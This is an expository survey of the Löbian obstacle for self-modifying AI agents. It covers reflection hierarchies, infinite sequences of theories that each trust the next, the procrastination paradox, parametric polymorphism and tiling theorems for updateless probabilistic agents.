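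The descending agent never has to accept anything new, because if T(α) is sound, so is every theory its descendants use. But its designers must first extend their own trust up to T(α), and they need good reason to be confident that T(α) is sound and, if α is infinite, that their notation for α is genuine. If they mistakenly used the number lim(e) from the second section, which is below itself, their agent could approve exact copies of itself forever, but only because its theory would be inconsistent, and it could approve anything else too.

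### Whether people have the same difficulty

People change how they think without proving that the change is safe. A mathematician learns a new method, becomes convinced that it is an improvement, and relies on the judgment she will have next year. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless claim that any such difficulty must apply to humans too, and that a machine could use any method humans have for getting around it. If they are right, the Löbian obstacle does not support Lucas's idea that minds can do something machines can't.

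Their claim assumes that human reasoning is computable. Nothing in the debate about Lucas's argument refutes this assumption. If it is true, some program could reproduce whatever a person does when she trusts herself, which supports the claim that a machine could use the human method, at least by imitating a person closely enough.

But the claim that people share the difficulty needs more than computability, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to every computable reasoner. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about belief, together with the existence of sentences that refer to themselves:

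- The agent believes everything its logic proves.
- If it believes φ and believes "if φ then ψ", it believes ψ.
- If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.

Provability in T satisfies the corresponding conditions, but people's beliefs don't, because we overlook consequences of what we believe and are sometimes wrong about what we believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics of more human-like belief that avoid the obstacle.

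Reasoning that isn't based on proof may also avoid the limits Löb's theorem places on self-trust. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates a quantity from heuristic arguments. Such a program would trust itself if it raised its estimate after seeing an argument that a good argument for a large value exists, even without seeing that good argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but it is hard to be sure without a much clearer idea of how the program would work.

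So people may not have the difficulty, but their way of avoiding it may not suit a machine that rewrites itself. Carlson's knower can trust everything she knows because she doesn't know which program she is. An agent that examines its own program before changing it does know which program it is, so by Reinhardt's theorem it can't also know that it is truthful.

People also accept a lot of error. A person makes relatively few major changes to how she thinks, and others can correct her afterwards. A self-improving machine might make a billion small changes in a row. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, one would expect about a thousand mistakes, any of which could change the machine's goals. A perfect simulation of a careful person would have her error rate as well as her self-trust. This risk of accumulated error is the main reason for wanting formal proofs, and it doesn't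 depend on the claim that humans share the obstacle.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions how much confidence the proofs would add. To prove anything about the world, an agent has to assume which environments are likely and that its memory is reliable, so the conclusion is no more certain than a statistical calculation based on the same assumptions. This is a fair objection to a proof that the vault will stay shut, since the hinges might fail. It is a weaker objection to line 3, because whether the child's theory is sound for statements about numbers doesn't depend on the environment. Also, a new reasoning error could occur at each of the billion changes, whereas one assumption about memory might cover them all.

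*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period, since the obstacle rules out full certification. Like the agent at level ω, a designer who uses this approach has to decide in advance how far the guarantee will extend.

### Alexander's argument about created agents

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, arrives at a similar descent without assuming that agents need proofs before they act. His agents are idealized machines that know all the logical consequences of what they know. He measures the intelligence of a truthful agent by the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. As the discussion of Good's contest showed, an agent that knows another's code and knows that the other is truthful can name an ordinal that the other can't. So if an agent X creates a truthful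 agent Y and knows Y's code and truthfulness, X is more intelligent than Y on this measure. There can't be an infinite sequence of agents in which each creates the next in this way.

In biology, the Knight–Darwin law states that no species reproduces by self-fertilization forever without an occasional cross. Alexander's version replaces organisms with artificial agents. This version also covers an agent that rewrites itself, as long as the agent knows beforehand what the resulting code will be and that the result will be truthful.

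Even if X picks Y's design from a list by rolling dice, X can know that Y will be truthful only if it knows that every design on the list is truthful. Every possible child is then still less intelligent than X.

X can name the larger ordinal by writing a program that contains Y's code, without having to run that code. Y may therefore be much faster than X and better at practical problems, even though it knows notations only for smaller ordinals. Alexander compares this to a game studied by Kirby and Paris, in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually.

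An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself. But it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which Reinhardt's theorem forbids. Likewise, a tiling agent can't approve a child at its own level.

But the two results restrict different things. A tiling agent's rule forbids it to build a child that it can't prove safe, while Alexander's agents can build any child, including one that is more intelligent on his measure. A parent X might give its child Y an axiom that X only suspects is true. If the axiom is true, Y may know of larger ordinals than X does, but X doesn't know that Y is truthful.

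This weakens Alexander's 2019 use of the theorem as a reason to doubt that machines could keep designing more intelligent ones. A designer can want its product to be truthful without knowing that it is. Engineers often rely on a product because it has passed tests, without knowing that it will never fail. A machine that accepted such evidence could design a more intelligent one, at the risk that the new machine would believe falsehoods.

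The theorem also doesn't apply when two creators, X and X′, keep their parts of Y's program secret from each other. If they trust each other, both can still trust Y. But if a single earlier agent created both X and X′ by itself, and could infer Y's code and truthfulness from those of X and X′, Y would still be less intelligent than that agent. Alexander suggests that people who want to keep such machines under control might therefore limit their variety, in the extreme case to a single one. This method also has a drawback for building trustworthy machines, because neither creator can be allowed to inspect all of Y's program.

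Alexander considers the objection that Y can go on learning after X has created it. At any moment Y has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell X what they are, and X could then name a larger ordinal than Y again. But that X would be better informed than the X that created Y. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns that ε0 is an ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor who says so. Y could learn in this way about larger ordinals than X knew when it designed Y. To know in advance that Y would remain truthful, X would have to know that whatever the professor told Y would be true.

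## Infinite sequences of theories that each trust the next

A tiling agent that uses the stages of a progression can have only finitely many generations of successors, because ordinals can't descend forever. But agents don't have to use these stages. There might be theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on without end, each of which proves uniform reflection for the next. An agent that reasons in T_0 could then build a child that reasons in T_1, and the chain would never have to stop. (The subscripts count generations, so they go up as the agents hand over control.)

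Gödel's theorem rules out circles of trust. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that if T_0 proved the consistency of T_1, T_1 that of T_2, and T_2 that of T_0, then T_0 could chain these proofs together and prove its own consistency. This argument doesn't apply to an infinite sequence that never returns to T_0.

### A definition without a starting point

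The obvious attempt defines T_n, for every n, as PA together with uniform reflection for T_(n+1). This definition makes sense even though every theory is defined in terms of the next. The construction that gave a single formula for all the stages of a progression also gives one for "y is an axiom of T_n".

All these theories are inconsistent. Let I be the statement "every T_n is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves I. Then each T_n, which contains PA, proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent. But T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, by reflection for 0 = 1, so every T_n is inconsistent. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves I, then I", and by Löb's theorem it proves I. Since PA is sound, I is true.

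Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* gets the same result from a theorem of Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, who used Löb's theorem to show that any two sequences that fit a definition of this kind have the same theorems, even if the definition has no starting point. The sequence in which every theory is inconsistent fits the definition used here, so it is the only solution.

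The proof using I assumes only that each theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next, and that PA proves the single statement that this holds for every n. So if every theory in an infinite sequence is consistent and proves the consistency of the next, PA cannot prove that they all do so.

### A condition that never fails

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff achieved this by making the trust conditional. In their sequence, T_n is PA with the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

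> If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if T_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in it, and PA can prove this for any particular n by direct computation. So T_n proves uniform reflection for T_(n+1). But PA doesn't prove that ZF is consistent, so it can't prove that the condition holds for every n.

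The proof that these theories are consistent starts inside ZF:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. The extra axioms of T_n then have a false condition, so T_n has the same theorems as PA. T_(n−1) is PA with uniform reflection for PA. Continuing back to the start, T_0 is the nth stage of the ordinary progression.
3. ZF proves that all these finite stages are consistent, so T_0 is consistent.

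ZF thus proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. ZF proves this, so it also proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence T_0 is consistent if ZF is. The later theories are then consistent too. If T_1 were inconsistent, T_0 would prove both that T_1 is inconsistent and that it is consistent, and the same reasoning applies at each further step.

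The defect is that each of these theories proves that ZF is inconsistent, which also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves "every T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent", and take any n. If n codes a contradiction in ZF, then T_n can verify it. If it doesn't, then T_n trusts T_(n+1) and proves that T_(n+1) proves ZF inconsistent, so T_n also proves ZF inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n, so by Löb's theorem the quoted statement is true.

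An agent that reasons in T_0 therefore believes that the condition will fail for some later generation, and that the trust will stop there. It believes it is at some finite level of the ordinary progression, but it cannot say which one. The agent can build successors forever only because these beliefs are false.

Albert Visser had already described such a sequence in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh's proof of his theorem uses the same condition on ZF.

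### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only non-standard models. This means that none of the theories is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so even a cleverer condition can't keep them from proving something false.

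The theorem is easiest to understand through an example. Someone has to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. Agent 0 can press it today or leave it to agent 1, who faces the same choice tomorrow, and so on. Agent n reasons in T_n. It leaves the button alone if T_n proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. It can argue:

1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
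2. If it leaves the button alone, T_(n+1) proves that a still later agent will press it.
3. What T_(n+1) proves is true, so in that case a still later agent will press it.
4. Either way, some agent after me will press the button.

So agent n does not press the button. Every other agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it, although every T_n proves that some agent will.

The example also gives a proof of the theorem for any sequence that a program can list. "Agent n presses the button" means that T_n doesn't prove a certain sentence, so we can define the agents in arithmetic for whatever theories we like. Each theory then proves a false sentence. The argument doesn't need full uniform reflection, because line 3 uses it only for the sentence "some agent after n+1 presses the button". "Agent n presses the button" is Π_1, because it means that no proof exists, so the sentence in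 line 3 is Σ_2.

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a simple approach that avoids the Löbian obstacle allows an agent to put off an important task forever. They treat this problem as the obstacle's counterpart.

A commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them. The problem does disappear if there is a last agent and everyone knows when its turn comes, since that agent has nobody to leave the button to. But the sequence was meant to be endless so that the number of generations wouldn't have to be fixed in advance, and the mistake appears on the first day, when agent 0 proves something false.

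### Trusting only that the child is consistent

In work with Paul Christiano, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids false theorems by asking for less trust. T_n is now PA with a single extra axiom:

> If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent.

With consistency statements in place of uniform reflection, the earlier proof still shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. This time they are also sound, because T_(n+1) is consistent and so the one axiom that T_n adds to PA is true.

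This is enough trust for some goals. PA can prove that consistent theories extending it prove no false Π_1 sentences, so T_n proves that every Π_1 theorem of T_(n+1) is true. Suppose the goal is that the world is never destroyed, and that a bounded computation can settle whether it has been destroyed before any given time. Then "if the child performs b, the world is never destroyed" is a Π_1 sentence for each action b, and the parent can complete the argument from the previous section that building the child is safe. Keeping the vault shut is another goal of this kind. Getting the button pressed isn't, because it requires something to happen.

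Each theory is still slightly weaker than its parent, since T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) does and also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. But Fallenstein points out that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals never increase, so they must all be the same from some generation on. He conjectures that they equal the ordinal of PA from the start. He is right if we measure strength by the functions a theory proves total, because each T_n is PA with one true Π_1 sentence added, and such sentences add no provably total functions. A parent can prove that some programs always halt when its child can't, but for each such program, the child can prove that another program computing the same function always halts.

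Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of theories that each prove the consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it can, even if the theories must all be sound. They also showed that, for a sequence of consistent theories, PA cannot prove in a single general statement that each theory proves the consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh add that the known examples generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build such a sequence from natural theories alone.

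### Between consistency and full soundness

There are many degrees of trust between consistency and uniform reflection. Call a theory m-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π_m sentence. An extension of PA is m-consistent exactly when all its Σ_m theorems are true, or equivalently, when all its Π_(m+1) theorems are true. Ordinary consistency is the case m = 0.

Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh found that a program can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the 1-consistency of the next, but no program can list such a sequence for 2-consistency.

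The button example explains the negative result for extensions of PA. If T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 2-consistent, then T_n can trust T_(n+1) about Σ_2 sentences, including "some agent after n+1 presses the button". Every T_n therefore proves that a later agent will press the button. This Σ_2 sentence is false, so none of the theories is 2-consistent.

For 1-consistency, the condition about ZF no longer works. The theories would again prove that ZF is inconsistent, since this is a Σ_1 sentence and each theory would trust the next about such sentences. Łełyk and Walsh describe a general construction that uses a condition whose failure is harder to express. Take a sound theory S that is somewhat stronger than the theories in the sequence. T_n contains the axiom "T_(n+1) is 1-consistent" provided that:

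> Every Σ_1 sentence that has a proof in S with a code of at most n is true.

This holds for every n because S is sound. A program can confirm it for any given n by searching for a witness for each of the finitely many sentences. But the statement that the condition fails for some n is now Σ_2, and assuming the next theory's 1-consistency doesn't let a theory derive the Σ_2 sentences that the next one proves. So the argument that showed the earlier theories were unsound no longer works. If the new theories start from PA, they are all sound, because the axiom each one adds is true.

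With this much trust, an agent can also pursue Π_2 goals, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". But the program that lists the axioms of T_n has to finish searching for witnesses before it can list the axiom about T_(n+1). The search time grows faster than any function that S proves total, so later agents would have to wait absurdly long before they could approve a child.

### Sequences that no program can list

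Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov independently asked whether sequences for 2-consistency become possible with a program that can consult an oracle for the halting problem, which settles whether any given program halts. Each theory would still have a computable list of axioms, and only the sequence as a whole would be out of reach for ordinary programs. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. These are their results for 2-consistency:

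| What the formula gives for each theory | A formula that works | Formulas that can't work |
|---|---|---|
| Its axioms | Π_1 | Σ_1 |
| A program for it, which the preceding theory knows only by this description | Π_2 | Σ_2 |
| A program for it, which the preceding theory directly proves to be 2-consistent | None given | Σ_2 |

(The results in the last row assume that each theory proves that there is a next one, which is part of the definition in the other cases. For m-consistency with larger m, all the subscripts go up by m − 2.)

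An oracle for the halting problem can decide any Π_1 formula, so the answer is yes if the oracle only has to recognise axioms. The answer is no if it has to produce a program for each theory, since it would then give a Σ_2 description. In the second row, T_n proves that whatever program fits the description lists a 2-consistent theory, but T_n need not prove which program that is. Carlson's knower trusted herself in a similar way, without knowing her own code. This doesn't help an agent that builds its successor, because the agent has to install a particular program in the successor and prove that this program is safe.

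No arithmetical formula can describe an infinite sequence of sound theories if each must prove uniform reflection for the next, rather than just some level of consistency. The button argument shows this with one change. T_n may not prove which theory comes next, so we let every agent also use all true sentences up to some fixed complexity, including the one that identifies the next theory. Reflection for T_(n+1) still covers what its agent can prove using these sentences. Nobody presses the button, and every agent proves a falsehood from its theory and some true sentences, so none of the theories is sound.

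Yet such infinite sequences do exist. The proof that some paths through O are incomplete used a number b outside O for which the theory T_b is sound. Because b is outside O, there is an infinite descending sequence of numbers below it. The theories at these numbers are sound, and each includes uniform reflection for the next. But no such sequence below b is hyperarithmetical, so no arithmetical formula describes any of them.

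So an endless sequence can't combine soundness, full trust and an arithmetical description, although it can have any two of them:

| Construction | Sound? | What each theory proves about the next | Description of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on ZF, with uniform reflection | No | Uniform reflection | A program |
| Condition on ZFC, with consistency | Yes | Consistency | A program |
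| Condition on Σ_1 theorems of S | Yes | 1-consistency | A program |
| The same for Σ_m theorems, m ≥ 2 | Yes | m-consistency | An arithmetical formula, but no program |
| Descent below a suitable b outside O | Yes | Uniform reflection | No arithmetical formula |

Only the first three rows are useful for agents, because an agent must be able to write its successor's program. Of these, only the second is both sound and practical.

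### Trust for κ steps

Fallenstein also proposed a way for all generations to use the same theory, called parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some number that the theory doesn't specify. In a simple version, the theory T_κ has this axiom for each formula φ(x, κ):

> If κ > 0, then for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

An agent at time t may perform an action only if it proves in T_κ that no harm will happen up to time t + κ. Suppose it wants to build a child that follows the same rule from time t + 1, and it has checked that building the child does no harm at time t. If κ is 0, it has nothing more to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the child will perform an action only after proving that no harm follows up to time t + 1 + κ. The axiom lets the parent replace κ by κ − 1 in what the child has proved, so the parent can conclude that no harm follows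 up to time t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, as the rule requires. The child can approve a grandchild in the same way, and the theories don't get weaker from one generation to the next.

All the theorems of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for, by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the extra axioms hold trivially, so the theorems are true. If the theorems are true with κ = k, then the extra axioms are true with κ = k + 1, and so are the theorems. So if an agent proves that an action does no harm up to time t + κ, the action never does harm. We can see this from outside T_κ, but the agent can't, because T_κ has no axiom that lets it generalise from κ to all numbers.

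Löb's theorem doesn't make T_κ inconsistent, because T_κ trusts itself only if κ > 0, which it can't prove. If κ > 0 were added as an axiom, T_κ would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. The agent can therefore trust its descendants only if its theory lacks that axiom.

Such an agent has to press the button at once, because it must prove that someone will press it by time t + κ, and this must hold even for κ = 0. It can't wait even if there is a good reason to. If the button has a fixed deadline, we can give the agent the goal of not letting the deadline pass with the button unpressed. It can then leave pressing the button to its successors until the last day.

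### Agents that estimate probabilities

Abram Demski, who also worked on these problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He explained in an online discussion that results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and rely on solutions that look less suspicious, and that he thinks maximising expected value is a better model of how agents act. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and check what happens when the assumptions don't quite hold, than require a proof of safety for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

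Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems of this kind for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in, so it should have little reason to restrict its future choices. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent pays on heads because, before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying.

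In Dai's later version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. Fairness makes the two plans equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is correct, but it explains little about trust because the agent works out all its future decisions in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.

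In Dai's original version, the agent chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will do in other situations. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. An agent with this problem would have a reason to change itself, so a tiling theorem has to assume the problem away. The main theorem has five assumptions:

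- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fairness.** Such an action has the same expected utility as an outwardly identical action without self-modification, given that the agent would make the fixed response anyway.
- **Faith in its own choice.** The agent expects at least as much from combining its best action now with "whatever response is best later" as from the best specific pair of choices.
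- **Coordination.** It is certain that the later response it would choose by itself is also the best one to combine with its best action now.
- **Knowledge of its decision rule.** It is certain that it will choose by this rule, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the alternatives. Fairness implies that the action is worth as much as a specific pair of choices, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By the third assumption, the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and making whatever response is best later. The last two assumptions imply that the agent will make that best response anyway, so it gains nothing by fixing its response now.

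Unlike the earlier argument, this one respects the Vingean principle, at least formally, because the agent trusts its later choice based on how it will make that choice. But the third assumption largely fills the role that reflection had for the proof-based agents, and Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent that has to think to find a good move usually wouldn't know this.

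The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and others have a framework in which probabilities can refer to themselves without contradiction, but no computer could carry out the calculations. Demski and colleagues therefore want to build on logical induction, in which a program gradually improves the probabilities it assigns to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. But updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and such a program's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues describe further conditions that might solve this problem and conjecture that a more realistic tiling theorem would follow.

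They expect to be able to relax the limit of one response per modification, but not to remove it for agents that learn from experience. If a modification changes infinitely many of an agent's responses, the agent has seen only some of the consequences at any given time, so it can't learn from experience whether the whole change was good.
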